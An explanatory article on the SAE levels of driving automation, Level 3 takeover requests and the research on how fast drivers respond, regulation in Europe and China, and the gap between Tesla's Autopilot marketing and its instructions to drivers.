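When a system fails or the car leaves its operating domain, someone or something has to drive on or bring the car to a stable stop. SAE calls this the fallback. The 2021 edition divides the work as follows:

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers and controls speed | System | System | System |
| Watches the road and responds | Driver, with limited help from the system | System | System |
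| Provides the fallback | Driver | Fallback-ready user, who becomes the driver | System |
| Keeps the system within its operating domain | Driver | System | System |
| When the person asks to drive | System lets go at once | System lets go at once | System may delay |

The first row is the same at all three levels, so nobody can tell the level from the way the car steers.

A Level 3 system must continue driving for "at least several seconds" after a takeover request, but SAE International gives no exact time. The system must also hand over control immediately if the person wants to drive, because they may have noticed a fault that it does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A Level 4 system can delay the handover until it is safer. For example, it may first move the car out of a fast convoy with small gaps, like the strings of cars in the Iowa simulator.

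### Why the level follows the design

Manufacturers assign the level themselves. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could establish it, because the level reflects what the maker expects of the person inside, and a test can only show what the car did on certain roads. The maker builds that expectation into the design and explains it in the owner's manual.

Misuse does not change a system's level. A user who falls asleep at Level 3 is still the fallback-ready user. Otherwise the system would stop being Level 3 whenever its user fell asleep, and nobody could say what the user had done wrong.

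This gives manufacturers a good deal of power, but they can't just choose a level that makes a system look more advanced. SAE International accepts that an outsider may point out that a supposed Level 4 system is actually Level 3 because it sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback. It does not accept the further conclusion that the system is unsafe or violates the standard, because J3016 sets no requirements.

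### One car on one trip

A commuter owns a car with four features, a combination SAE International uses as an example. She leaves home with all four off, so she is driving at Level 0. Automatic emergency braking is ready to intervene, but it doesn't affect the level because the scale covers only sustained driving. On the main road she moves to Level 1 by switching on adaptive cruise control, which keeps her distance from the car ahead.

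On the motorway, a second feature steers as well. This is Level 2, and the driver still has to watch the road. When traffic slows to a crawl, she switches to the traffic-jam feature, which is Level 3, and can now answer her email. When the jam clears, the car is about to leave that feature's operating domain, so it issues a takeover request, and she takes the wheel and becomes the driver again.

If she now returns to the Level 2 feature, the car will steer itself and feel much as it did in the jam, but she would be neglecting her job if she answered email. This similarity could cause the mode confusion that Calspan's analysts feared on the automated highway.

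At the car park, she gets out and uses a Level 4 feature to send the car to find a space. SAE International calls her a "driverless operation dispatcher" because she is outside the car; if she had stayed inside, she would be a passenger. The standard classifies features rather than vehicles because one car can operate at several levels, as hers has at five on this trip. An advertisement calling it a "Level 4 car" would be accurate only for the few minutes in the car park.

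### A ladder with a top rung

*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the objections to the scale. Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, for example, argued in 2020 that the levels imply that automation increases in a straight line, that it directly replaces human work and that more of it is better. Level 5 then looks like the obvious goal, and people overlook ways to share the driving with machines.

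SAE International states in the standard that the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are only names, like those of bus routes, and do not put the levels in order. Level 4 is not meant to be better or more sophisticated than Level 2, or to come later.

This reply is only partly convincing. The levels have an order, since the system takes over more of the work at each step from 0 to 4, and at Level 5 its operating limits no longer apply. The same document credits SAE with adding distinctions that allow "a step-wise progression through the levels". The fair reading is that SAE ranks the levels by how much the system does and declines to say whether more is better. But people who see numbers from 0 to 5 will tend to assume that it is. The Japanese engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki (2018), in *何のための自動運転？* ("What is automated driving for?"), suggested that "modes" would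 be a better word than "levels".

Stayton and Stilgoe also object that the scale hides the conditions in which a system works. A robotaxi in city traffic and a slow shuttle on its own track can both be Level 4, although they have little in common. SAE International concedes most of this. It notes that airport shuttles on enclosed courses have operated at Level 4 for decades, and that a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. It also admits that it merged two independent questions, who drives and under what conditions, into one scale "for simplicity". It asks people to state the operating domain along with the level, though a description of the domain is too long for a headline.

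Stayton and Stilgoe disagree more sharply with J3016 about test cars. They argue that a prototype that needs a backup driver to stay safe is at most Level 3 in practice, whatever its maker hopes to sell, and that it brings the usual problems of handover and complacency. Under J3016, a Level 4 design remains Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it. Stayton and Stilgoe are right about the danger, but Level 3 is too generous a comparison. A Level 3 user may read, while a safety driver must watch the road all the time, as a driver must at Level 2. "Level 4" describes the product the company intends to make, but a description of how the prototype operates now would be more useful to people who share the road with it.

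### What happens when nobody answers

Inagaki's lecture also presents an argument he developed with Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer who had proposed a general scale of automation in 1978. Under the 2016 definition of Level 3, the system disengages "an appropriate time" after a takeover request. Inagaki and Sheridan ask whether that is sensible, since the person may not respond, and nobody would then be driving once the system disengaged.

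They compare this design with one that lets go only after confirming that the person has taken over, and otherwise brings the car to a stop. Let *p* be the probability that the person takes over in time, *a* the benefit when they do, *b* the benefit of an automatic stop, and *c* the cost of a moving car that nobody controls. The expected value of each design is:

- letting go when the time is up: *p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *c*
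- letting go only after a takeover: *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

The second value is higher by (1 − *p*) × (*b* + *c*), which is more than zero unless everyone always responds. A design that lets the person refuse the request has a value in between, because it protects people who know they can't take over but not those who never notice the request. The worst design gives up control almost as soon as the request sounds.

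The calculation assumes that drivers are equally likely to respond in both designs. Drivers who know the car will stop even if they don't respond might make less effort, which would reduce the advantage. But an uncontrolled car is so dangerous that responses would probably have to drop a lot to cancel the advantage.

Inagaki and Sheridan found that their preferred design matched the 2014 version of Level 4, which the 2016 revision had removed. The design fit neither the 2016 Level 3, where the human provides the fallback, nor the 2016 Level 4, where the system does not rely on a human to respond. They proposed either restoring the 2014 level between Levels 3 and 4 or widening Level 3 to include it.

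SAE International did neither in 2021, although it partly answered them. Under the new text, a Level 3 system may stop the car by itself in some circumstances, for instance if there is a clear hard shoulder. The text also describes a "failure mitigation strategy", in which the vehicle stops in its lane after the person has failed to respond for some time. But this strategy is optional and outside the scale, and the text keeps the wording about disengaging after an appropriate time. Regulators provide the protection instead, as in the United Nations rules for lane-keeping cars.

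### Crashes that engineers could foresee

Canellas and Haga, who study how people work with automation in aviation and the military, go further in *Unsafe At Any Level* (Communications of the ACM, 2020). They think the levels help cause crashes, and that Level 2 is the worst of them. They ask the reader to imagine a team of two in which only one member has the instructions. The other must take over without warning if the first cannot finish the job, and will take all the blame if the team fails.

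Canellas and Haga call the driver's duties at Level 2 a "leftover allocation", the result of automating whatever can be automated, a habit Bainbridge had described in industrial plants. They add that the driver must decide when the system is appropriate to use, even though its limits are often invisible from the driver's seat. J3016 assigns this duty without addressing what help the driver would need to carry it out.

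Canellas and Haga base their legal argument on the rule that a designer may be liable if, when an accident happened, scientists knew of a systematic relationship between such accidents and a precaution the designer did not take. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people are bad at monitoring for long periods. Canellas and Haga conclude that crashes with inattentive Level 2 drivers are foreseeable, and that a manufacturer cannot escape responsibility by telling drivers to pay attention.

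The evidence on monitoring is strong and supports the claim that such crashes are foreseeable, but it gives less reason to blame the scale. J3016 does not require anyone to sell a Level 2 system, or to sell one without good driver monitoring, which SAE International describes as useful at Levels 2 and 3. The case against the scale is stronger where regulators rely on it. Canellas and Haga wrote in 2020 that Level 2 was the highest level many American states allowed without formal regulation. Since the manufacturer assigns the level, it could avoid regulation by designing the car so that the human remains responsible for watching the road.

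### A convention, but for whom?

In her interview with SAE International, Wendling defended J3016 as a convention that "could be other than it is" but is comprehensive and consistent. Without it, she argued, critics would have no common language for their complaints. She also used J3016 to reject the term "Level 2-Plus", which some suppliers advertise, saying that no such level exists because a person either has to pay attention or does not.

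Wendling's claim that the standard is "not really aimed at the general public" is harder to accept. One of the standard's own guiding principles is to be useful in law, media and public discourse. SAE has published a chart of the levels since 2016 and redesigned it for consumers, according to SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019). She also expected the levels to end up as an icon on the window stickers of new cars.

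The public is confused about driving automation. Kim and colleagues cite a survey from before the first Level 3 car went on sale in Europe, in which 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. Product names and news reports may have contributed to this confusion as much as the levels have. Specialists also have difficulty with the levels. Kim and colleagues put lane keeping assistance at Level 1, but SAE leaves it off the scale because it intervenes only for a moment. They probably mean systems that steer continuously, but the mix-up supports their complaint about clarity.

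### Starting from the person

Several alternatives to the SAE levels start from what the person has to do. Philip Koopman, an American specialist in automated vehicle safety, wrote a guide for the public that sorts cars by the driver's role. *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, from the American education campaign PAVE, presents this classification as a companion to the SAE levels, which engineers would continue to use.

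Smith keeps the levels and explains them differently. His *Driving Automation Definitions* starts with a simple rule: if you are expected to pay attention, you are still driving, however much the car helps. He then sorts trips by why a person might have to drive:

- You must drive for the whole trip.
- You will need to drive, if prompted, to maintain safety.
- You will need to drive, if prompted, to reach your destination.
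- You will not need to drive, but you may.
- You will not need to drive, and you may not.

Levels 3 and 4 are easiest to tell apart by what happens when a person ignores the prompt to take over. At Level 3 this may be dangerous, while at Level 4 the car stops safely and the person reaches the destination late. Smith also describes the level and the operating domain together as the developer's promise to the public, which turns SAE's "design intent" into something customers can hold a company to.

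In 2021 BASt, whose scale SAE had adopted, published a simpler one for the public with three modes: assisted, in which the driver must pay attention; automated, in which the person must take over on request; and autonomous, in which the person need do nothing. The European research project MEDIATOR put Levels 3 and 4 in one category, which removes the distinction a tired person most needs to know about. Kim and colleagues held a workshop with seven experts on what such a scale should do, and concluded that designing a clearly better one is far from straightforward. They also report research that tested other names for the levels and found none ideal for Levels 2, 3 and 4.

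None of these schemes makes the operating domain as easy to remember as a number. But Smith's rule helps with the dispute over test cars because it separates the person's role from the feature's level. SAE International allows a company to call its prototype's software Level 4, but under Smith's rule the safety driver is still driving because they have to pay attention.

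## Level 3 cars and the request to take over

Level 3 is the lowest level at which the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road. Carmakers sell it as free time in which a commuter in a traffic jam can answer email or watch a film while the car drives. Before a regulator can approve such a car, somebody has to turn that promise into requirements that state where the person may look away, how the car checks that they are still able to drive, how it asks them to take over, and what it does if they don't respond.

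UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, was the first international attempt to do this. It came into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes these systems as among the first products on the market that let a driver safely hand control to the vehicle. The regulation originally limited them to 60 km/h, which in practice restricted their use to traffic jams. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records the amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

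A separate regulation, No. 171, covers Level 2 systems. Its text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal website, explains why drivers using these systems may not look away. Only an automated driving system can manage every situation reasonably expected in its operating domain without the driver's help, so only such a system may let the driver disengage.

### Switching the system on

The system is off each time the engine starts, and the driver must switch it on deliberately. Under the United Nations rules, it may start only if the road and weather are suitable, a self-check finds no fault and a data recorder is working. The recorder stores handovers between the system and the driver, so investigators can find out after a crash which of them was driving.

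The person must also be in the driver's seat with the belt fastened, and the cabin sensors must detect that they are available. If they leave the seat for more than a second or undo the belt, the car issues a takeover request. The manufacturer chooses which signs of availability the car checks for and has to justify the choice with evidence.

Under these conditions, engineers may assume that the user is awake, seated and ready to drive. Sensors can easily check whether the user is seated and belted, but monitoring their eyes is harder. The conditions do not include holding a driving licence, which is a matter for national law. Sensors also cannot establish whether a person who blinks normally has understood what the system does, or show in advance whether that person will put a film aside when asked to take over. Regulation 157 allows the customer imagined in government strategy papers to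 do other things, provided they remain able to take over at any moment.

Drivers can take back control at any time by turning the wheel firmly enough, or by braking or accelerating while they hold it. Braking firmly without a hand on the wheel slows the car and triggers a takeover request, but the system keeps steering. The off switch has to resist accidental use, for instance by requiring a double press. A rule like this would have helped the Level 2 drivers who switched off their system by accident. To guard against mode confusion, the car must not automatically enter another mode that keeps steering or controlling speed after the driver switches the system off. The system may weaken or ignore a driver's input only if that input would itself create an imminent risk of collision.

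### Ten seconds on the road

The sequence below shows what happens if nobody responds to a takeover request. The distances assume that the car holds its speed until the minimal risk manoeuvre begins and then brakes steadily at 4 m/s² in its own lane.

| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance covered at 60 km/h | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a symbol, adds a sound or vibration, blanks the film | 0 m | 0 m |
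| 4 s at the latest | Intensifies the warning and includes a vibration | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre with hazard lights | 167 m | 361 m |
| 14 s (from 60 km/h) or 19 s (from 130 km/h) | Comes to a standstill | 201 m | 524 m |

At 130 km/h, the car in this example must issue the request to take over at least 524 metres before a motorway exit so that it can stop in time. A car that moves to the hard shoulder needs more room, since it normally has to wait three seconds after the manoeuvre begins before it changes lanes. Manufacturers may offer speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can make such a lane change.

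An unexpected obstacle leaves less time. If the sensors first detect a blocked lane 200 metres ahead at 130 km/h, the car would reach it in five and a half seconds at unchanged speed, so the person cannot have ten seconds to take over. The car can still stop within that distance. It needs 163 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s², and 130 metres at 5 m/s², above which the regulation classes braking as an emergency manoeuvre. Since the software has to avoid the obstacle, the human is needed mainly to resume the journey, for example by driving round the cones.

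The human driver matters more for safety if the system fails badly. The car may then start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately, and may no longer be able to meet the other requirements. The regulation requires only that the car "aim" to make a safe handover possible.

When the car has stopped after an unanswered request, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The driver cannot use the automation again until they restart the engine. Inagaki and Sheridan had called for this kind of design.

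### How long people take

An international standard defines takeover time as the interval between the request to take over and the start of manual driving. Researchers disagree about whether manual driving starts when the driver's hands are back on the wheel or at the first deliberate input, usually identified by a steering angle of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than a tenth of the way down. The second definition is more useful to designers because people grab the wheel almost by reflex, before they know what to do with it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles published from 2010 to 2025, uses the second definition.

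Their baseline is a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues. Mean takeover times across 520 sets of results ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration and not just a light. They were slower if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task.

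Drivers are also slower to take over when they have more time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers at 60 km/h took 2.07 seconds on average when they had three seconds, 2.98 when they had seven and 3.47 when they had eleven. Takeover time therefore has no fixed value, because it depends partly on the design of the experiment.

The effect of age is less consistent. Older people who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 for younger ones, but another experiment found no significant difference between age groups. In that experiment, traffic made more difference than a phone call. Young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic, while a phone call added less than half a second in either.

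### Fast takeovers can be bad ones

A driver can respond within two seconds and still hit something. Researchers call how well people drive after taking control "takeover quality", and it is often worse when people respond faster. One of the most cited experiments gave people travelling at 120 km/h either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. The five-second group responded faster, in 2.10 seconds compared with 2.89. But they also braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots, according to Schwarz, Brown and colleagues in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*. The seven-second group spent part of the extra time deciding what to do.

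Researchers have no agreed measure of takeover quality. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in the literature, from lane position to heart rate. A popular one is the minimum time to collision, which is how close, in seconds, the car came to hitting something. A larger value counts as better, but a driver can achieve it by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant for the people inside and dangerous if someone is close behind.

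Schwarz and colleagues found that after drivers had physically taken over, they needed another 15 to 25 seconds before their driving returned to normal. The study put 20 drivers aged 18 to 55 in a simulator at the University of Iowa, a full car body on a moving platform. While the car drove, the participants answered trivia questions on a tablet for a promised bonus of $15. In two half-hour drives they met roadworks, missing lane markings, a sharp curve, a slow vehicle and an exit. When the automation could not handle a situation, the car asked them to take over 5, 10 or 30 seconds beforehand.

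At 130 km/h, a car covers between 540 and 900 metres in those 15 to 25 seconds. Under Regulation 157, the handover is complete much sooner, as soon as an attentive person is holding the wheel. The regulation allows the car to assist the steering for a while afterwards and gradually withdraw. The figure of 15 to 25 seconds is rough because the study had only 20 participants, but an earlier study that Schwarz and colleagues cite found that it took up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car completely.

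How well people take over also depends on the situation they face. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had the same drivers face two hazards in a simulator, a moving pedestrian and a crash scene. Beforehand, the drivers had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task. The researchers also recorded heart rate, skin conductance and activity in the front of the brain.

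The type of hazard made the most difference. Drivers took longer and manoeuvred more variably when they met pedestrians than when they met the crash scene. The secondary tasks had smaller effects on the driving, and the bodily measurements varied less predictably. A conversation leaves the eyes free, so these results don't show that reading is harmless. But they do weaken the idea that a cabin camera can tell whether a driver is ready, because a driver in the same state may be ready for a parked wreck but not for someone walking into the road.

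### Designing for the slowest drivers

Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but a carmaker has to allow enough time for everyone who buys the car. Takeover times are right-skewed, with most people taking over fairly quickly and a few taking far longer.

The older readers mentioned above are a good example. Their mean was 4.33 seconds and their standard deviation 1.84. If one assumes a log-normal distribution, a common choice for data of this shape, one can estimate how many of them would not yet have touched the controls when a given budget ran out:

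| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet responded |
|---|---|
| 4.33 s (the average) | 42% |
| 7 s | 8% |
| 10 s | 1.2% |

The experiment involved little urgency, so some of these people may have finished their sentence before responding. The percentages are an illustration, not a forecast, but if the cars in one country issued a million requests a year to such drivers, 1.2 per cent would mean 12,000 were still unanswered after ten seconds. No realistic amount of warning time would reduce this to zero, so the automatic stop has to be reliable.

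Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, derive a safety limit from an average response time. They recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people, some of them at a broken-down car. Participants who knew what was coming responded to a request in 2.63 seconds on average. To allow for surprise, the researchers multiplied this by 1.35, a factor borrowed from earlier work, and treated the result of 3.55 seconds as the boundary between safe and unsafe takeovers. But whether 3.55 seconds is safe depends on how far away the broken-down car is, which an average response time doesn't measure. Their comparisons between people are more useful. Those with experience of control transitions and automated vehicles were less likely to respond late, and those who had been multitasking took longer.

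Responding is also only the beginning, as the Iowa results suggest. Liang and colleagues therefore split the time budget in two:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left for looking, deciding and manoeuvring. Across ten studies that recommended a time budget, the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the mean buffer was 6.00 seconds. The buffer was more than twice as long as the takeover time, which is the part researchers usually measure.

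Even this may be too short. In six of the eleven studies in the table of recommended time budgets, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, such as seven seconds in a study that compared four and seven. A longer budget might have done better. Where researchers tested budgets of up to a minute, they settled on ten seconds.

Giving everyone the maximum warning time also has drawbacks. If a request comes long before anything is visible, people may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues expect results to improve as the time budget grows, then level off and slowly worsen. They draw this curve as a hypothesis, without numbers. The best length evidently differs between people, as older participants in one experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15.

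### What simulators leave out

Most of these figures come from simulators, and the available road data show shorter times. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the figure in the meta-analysis. The likelier reason is that manufacturers' test drivers are employed to watch the road, while participants in experiments are often reading or playing a game, though real danger may also make people faster.

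Simulator drivers are also unusually well prepared. Those in Iowa had a practice drive and then met five events in half an hour, whereas the owner of a reliable Level 3 car might go for weeks without an unexpected request and forget what the symbol means. All the Iowa drivers took over in time, so the car never had to pull over by itself. It also never failed to issue a request when it needed one, a failure that Schwarz and colleagues consider particularly worrying.

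The equipment also matters, because someone looking at a tablet notices braking or a bend by feel. Schwarz and colleagues therefore regard a moving platform as important, but many experiments use a desk with screens and a gaming wheel. The participants are often young and always volunteers. Researchers cannot ethically recruit drunk or exhausted people, although some buyers will use these cars in that state. When drivers get very little time to take over, experimenters expect crashes, so they have no good alternative to a simulator.

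### Alarms, countdowns and shared steering

Engineers have tried several ways of getting the driver to take back control, each based on a different idea of the driver. Designers who use a plain alarm assume the driver will act as soon as they notice it, so they try to make it noticeable. People watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual signal and 1.88 seconds when it came with a vibration. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 20 metres in the half second saved, but the vibration does nothing to help the driver understand the traffic.

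A graded request is meant for a driver who is busy and would like to finish what they are doing. The car first advises the driver to prepare, and the request becomes urgent only later. In the test-track experiment that Google cited, people responded to a graded request far more slowly than to an urgent one, because they had the time. A graded request suits an exit that the car knows about from its map, but the car cannot give advance notice of something it has only just detected.

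With shared control, the human is more like a partner who takes back control gradually. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) tested this on 32 drivers with an average age of 25 in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*. After the request to take over, the car blended its own steering and pedal commands with the driver's in equal parts. A vehicle in front braked as hard as it could, either at the moment of the request or one second later.

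On average, drivers kept further from a collision when they shared control with the car than when they took over completely. In the urgent case, the minimum time to collision was more than 0.2 seconds longer with shared control for 26 of the 32 drivers. But when sharing control, drivers generally braked later, perhaps because they were counting on the car to help, and several crashed in the urgent case. The one driver who did clearly worse with shared control also reported a much higher mental workload.

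The experiment favoured shared control in a way that a real failure might not. The automation was a recording of an experienced driver's trip, so its half of the commands was always competent. In one scenario, the request was supposedly caused by something like a broken sensor. A car that has lost a sensor may give bad commands, and the driver would then have to counteract the car's half of the control.

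Liang and colleagues prefer an adaptive time budget, in which the car estimates how long each driver will need and times the request to match. The estimate would use the traffic, the driver's posture and gaze, and possibly their heart rate. This approach treats the driver as something for the car to measure. It could help slow drivers without annoying fast ones, but not all of the measurements are ready. The review describes gaze as a consistently validated signal in one place and as "emerging" in another. Azimi and colleagues' result suggests that an estimate based on the driver alone would miss much of what matters.

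An adaptive time budget also depends on how early the car knows about a problem. To give a driver five more seconds at 130 km/h, the car must know 180 metres earlier. This is possible for an exit, or for roadworks on an up-to-date map, but not for a load that has just fallen off a lorry. According to the review, a time budget "implicitly encodes assumptions about driver capability". An adaptive budget would make those assumptions separately for each driver, and a wrong estimate could leave a slow driver with less time than a fixed rule would have guaranteed.

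### Cars that customers could use

Honda was the first company to supply customers with a Level 3 car. In March 2021 it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan that could drive themselves in motorway traffic jams at up to about 50 km/h. It has since stopped making the Legend. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under Regulation 157 in December 2021 for its Drive Pilot system, and began selling it in Germany the following May. Drive Pilot was also designed for slow motorway traffic, with a limit of 60 km/h that Mercedes later raised to 95 km/h. In California and Nevada the limit was 40 mph (64 km/h). In 2024 BMW introduced a Level 3 system for its 7 Series that worked at up to 60 km/h.

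The regulation had permitted speeds up to 130 km/h since the start of 2023, but the products stayed far below that limit. Customers who paid for free time while driving got it only in heavy traffic. At the beginning of 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, which press reports attributed to weak demand and high costs.

Mercedes's newer systems are at Level 2. One of them, MB.Drive Assist Pro, assists the driver from point to point and is due to start with an early-access programme in selected Californian cities in December 2026 (Walford, 2026, in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). *Mercedes-Benz to Launch Hands-Free Automated Driving in 2027* (Slovick, 2026) describes plans to bring Level 2 driving to the United States and Germany. Although the title uses the phrase "automated driving", the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Mercedes is offering help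 on many more roads but no longer allowing drivers to look away. Its decision alone doesn't show that customers prefer this, since price and the number of usable roads changed together.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum went beyond lane keeping on motorways and approved rules for automated driving systems in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules come a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving failed to come true. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the draft regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The international motoring federation (FIA) welcomed the requirement to give users clear guidance, but warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that a car's technical ability to drive does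 not ensure that an everyday driver will know how to operate it safely.

### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

Interest in Level 3 has moved to China. In December 2025 the industry ministry gave its first conditional Level 3 permits to two saloons. Changan's was approved for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand was approved for Beijing motorways at up to 80 km/h. The permits covered only specified roads and operators and did not allow sales to the public. Foreign companies are preparing too. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Volkswagen received a permit to test Level 3 in Hefei and hopes to deliver cars in 2027.

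A mandatory Chinese national standard will apply to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, if the user of a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should stop at the roadside. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes stopping at the roadside unsafe. The Chinese rules thus resemble Regulation 157, and both require more than J3016 does.

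Chinese executives disagree about whether the effort is worthwhile. Jin Yuzhi, a senior vice-president of Huawei who runs its car-technology company, Yinwang, calls Level 3 a stage that nobody can skip on the way to full automation (武, 2026, *引望CEO靳玉志谈智驾下半场*, "Yinwang's CEO Jin Yuzhi on the second half of intelligent driving"). At Level 3, responsibility moves from the driver to the system or its maker. Jin argues that lawmakers need time to work out the rules for this and that users need time to adapt.

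He Xiaopeng, who chairs the carmaker XPeng, would go straight from Level 2 to Level 4. He sees Level 3 as only an enhanced Level 2, because it transfers responsibility without improving the user's experience or making the car safer. There is also a technical argument for skipping Level 3, since some companies expect one large model that turns sensor data directly into driving commands to serve at both Level 2 and Level 4 as it improves.

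He understates the benefit to the user, who may read in a Level 3 car but not in a Level 2 car. His argument about cost is stronger. To meet the United Nations or Chinese rules, a Level 3 car must avoid obstacles, handle its own failures and stop safely without help. Its maker therefore has to do much of the engineering that a Level 4 car would need on the same road, but the customer still has to stay awake in the driver's seat. The withdrawal of Drive Pilot fits this reasoning.

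Jin's claim that the Level 3 stage is unavoidable is too strong as a general rule, because Waymo went from supervised test cars to driverless taxis without selling a Level 3 product. But Waymo operates its own fleet in cities it has chosen and has staff to deal with problems. Private owners also drive on roads where the automation does not work, and they will have to take over there. For privately owned cars, Jin may well be right that people and laws need the intermediate stage.

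Both men have a commercial interest in their answer, and the report of their dispute gives no crash figures for either side. Forecasts don't settle the dispute either. Wan Gang, the honorary president of the China Association for Science and Technology, expects Level 3 to exceed 35 per cent of the Chinese market by 2030. Level 2 and above made up 70 per cent in September 2026.

### Asleep at Level 3

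On 20 November 2026 another Huawei executive, Yu Chengdong, told the audience at the launch of the Stelato V8 that people would be able to sleep while driving at Level 3. He said they shouldn't sleep too deeply, because the car would wake them in 20 seconds or so. About two hours later he posted a correction saying that the V8 had the hardware for Level 3, but customers were getting Level 2 and must not sleep. This account comes from a self-published article by 次元造物集 (2026), *L3自动驾驶开放后，驾驶员在车内真的可以睡觉吗？* ("Once Level 3 is available, can the driver really sleep in the car?").

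The correction dealt with the car on sale but did not withdraw the prediction, which conflicts with the rules. The new Chinese standard requires the car to confirm from at least two indicators, within each 30-second period, that the user is able to drive. If it cannot, it must issue a takeover request. Regulation 157 has much the same test, so a properly working car approved under either rule would keep waking a sleeping user.

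Huawei is testing Level 3 on motorways at 120 km/h, a speed at which a car travels 667 metres in 20 seconds. If a newly woken driver then needed as long to settle as the alert drivers in Iowa, the car would travel another 500 to 830 metres before they were driving normally. It could well take longer, because people who have just woken are usually groggy. The car would have to predict problems more than a kilometre ahead or handle them without the driver.

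Sleeping would be reasonable if the car could pull over by itself whenever the sleeper failed to wake. But SAE International would class such a car as Level 4, because it would not depend on the sleeper for its safety. Yu described the comfort of Level 4 but called it Level 3. For now, the V8 offers neither level, and its buyers have to supervise the car with their eyes on the road.

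## Tesla Autopilot and the driver as supervisor

Since 2015, Tesla has sold driver-assistance systems that make the driver a supervisor. Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving are both Level 2 systems, so the driver must watch the road and correct the software whenever it goes wrong. In its publicity, Tesla has also told owners that their cars will soon drive themselves or already do.

### Promises and instructions

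When Tesla launched Autopilot in October 2015, it compared the system to those airline pilots use in clear conditions, but added that the driver was "still responsible for, and ultimately in control of, the car", according to a blog post quoted by GPS World. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the software was not good enough for drivers to "abdicate responsibility". Top Gear reported him saying, however, that in slow traffic it worked "almost to the point where you can take your hands off the wheel". He also said that drivers, not Tesla, would be liable for crashes.

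A year later Tesla announced that all its new cars had "Full Self-Driving Hardware" and predicted that full autonomy would make a Tesla substantially safer than a human driver, in a statement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016). A Tesla commercial stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". According to a pre-trial ruling by the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the film-makers staged parts of the commercial, and one car crashed during production.

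In 2017 Musk said that in about two years owners would be able to sleep in their cars. In April 2019 he compared the human driver to a lift operator, whose lever would only make an automatic lift more dangerous. He expected that by 2020 at the latest, human intervention would make a Tesla less safe.

Tesla meanwhile kept telling customers to supervise the system. In October 2020, a disclaimer on its website said that the $8,000 Full Self-Driving package did not make a car autonomous. In an article that NDTV carried, Steven Shladover, a Berkeley engineer who had studied automated driving for 40 years, described the company's marketing as "actively misleading people". Tesla first labelled the system "Beta" and later "Supervised", a change that InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers* welcomed as less ambiguous. In a release note that Teslascope reproduces, Tesla warns owners not to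 "become complacent" and tells them that the car can drive "almost anywhere" under their supervision.

A careful reader can reconcile most of the promises with the instructions, because those promises concern the future and the instructions concern the present. The commercial is harder to reconcile with the instructions because it described a car already on the road. The name Full Self-Driving is also harder to reconcile, because customers buy the software under that name today for what it may become.

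### What the system may do in late 2026

After the driver chooses a destination, Full Self-Driving attempts the whole trip, including city streets, junctions, roundabouts and parking. Owners must watch a video and pass a short quiz before using it. An earlier American edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. In the edition for the Dutch market, Tesla lets drivers take their hands off if a cabin camera can see that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free. It also tells them, "You are driving Model S at all times." Some owners use the system for 95 per cent of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026).

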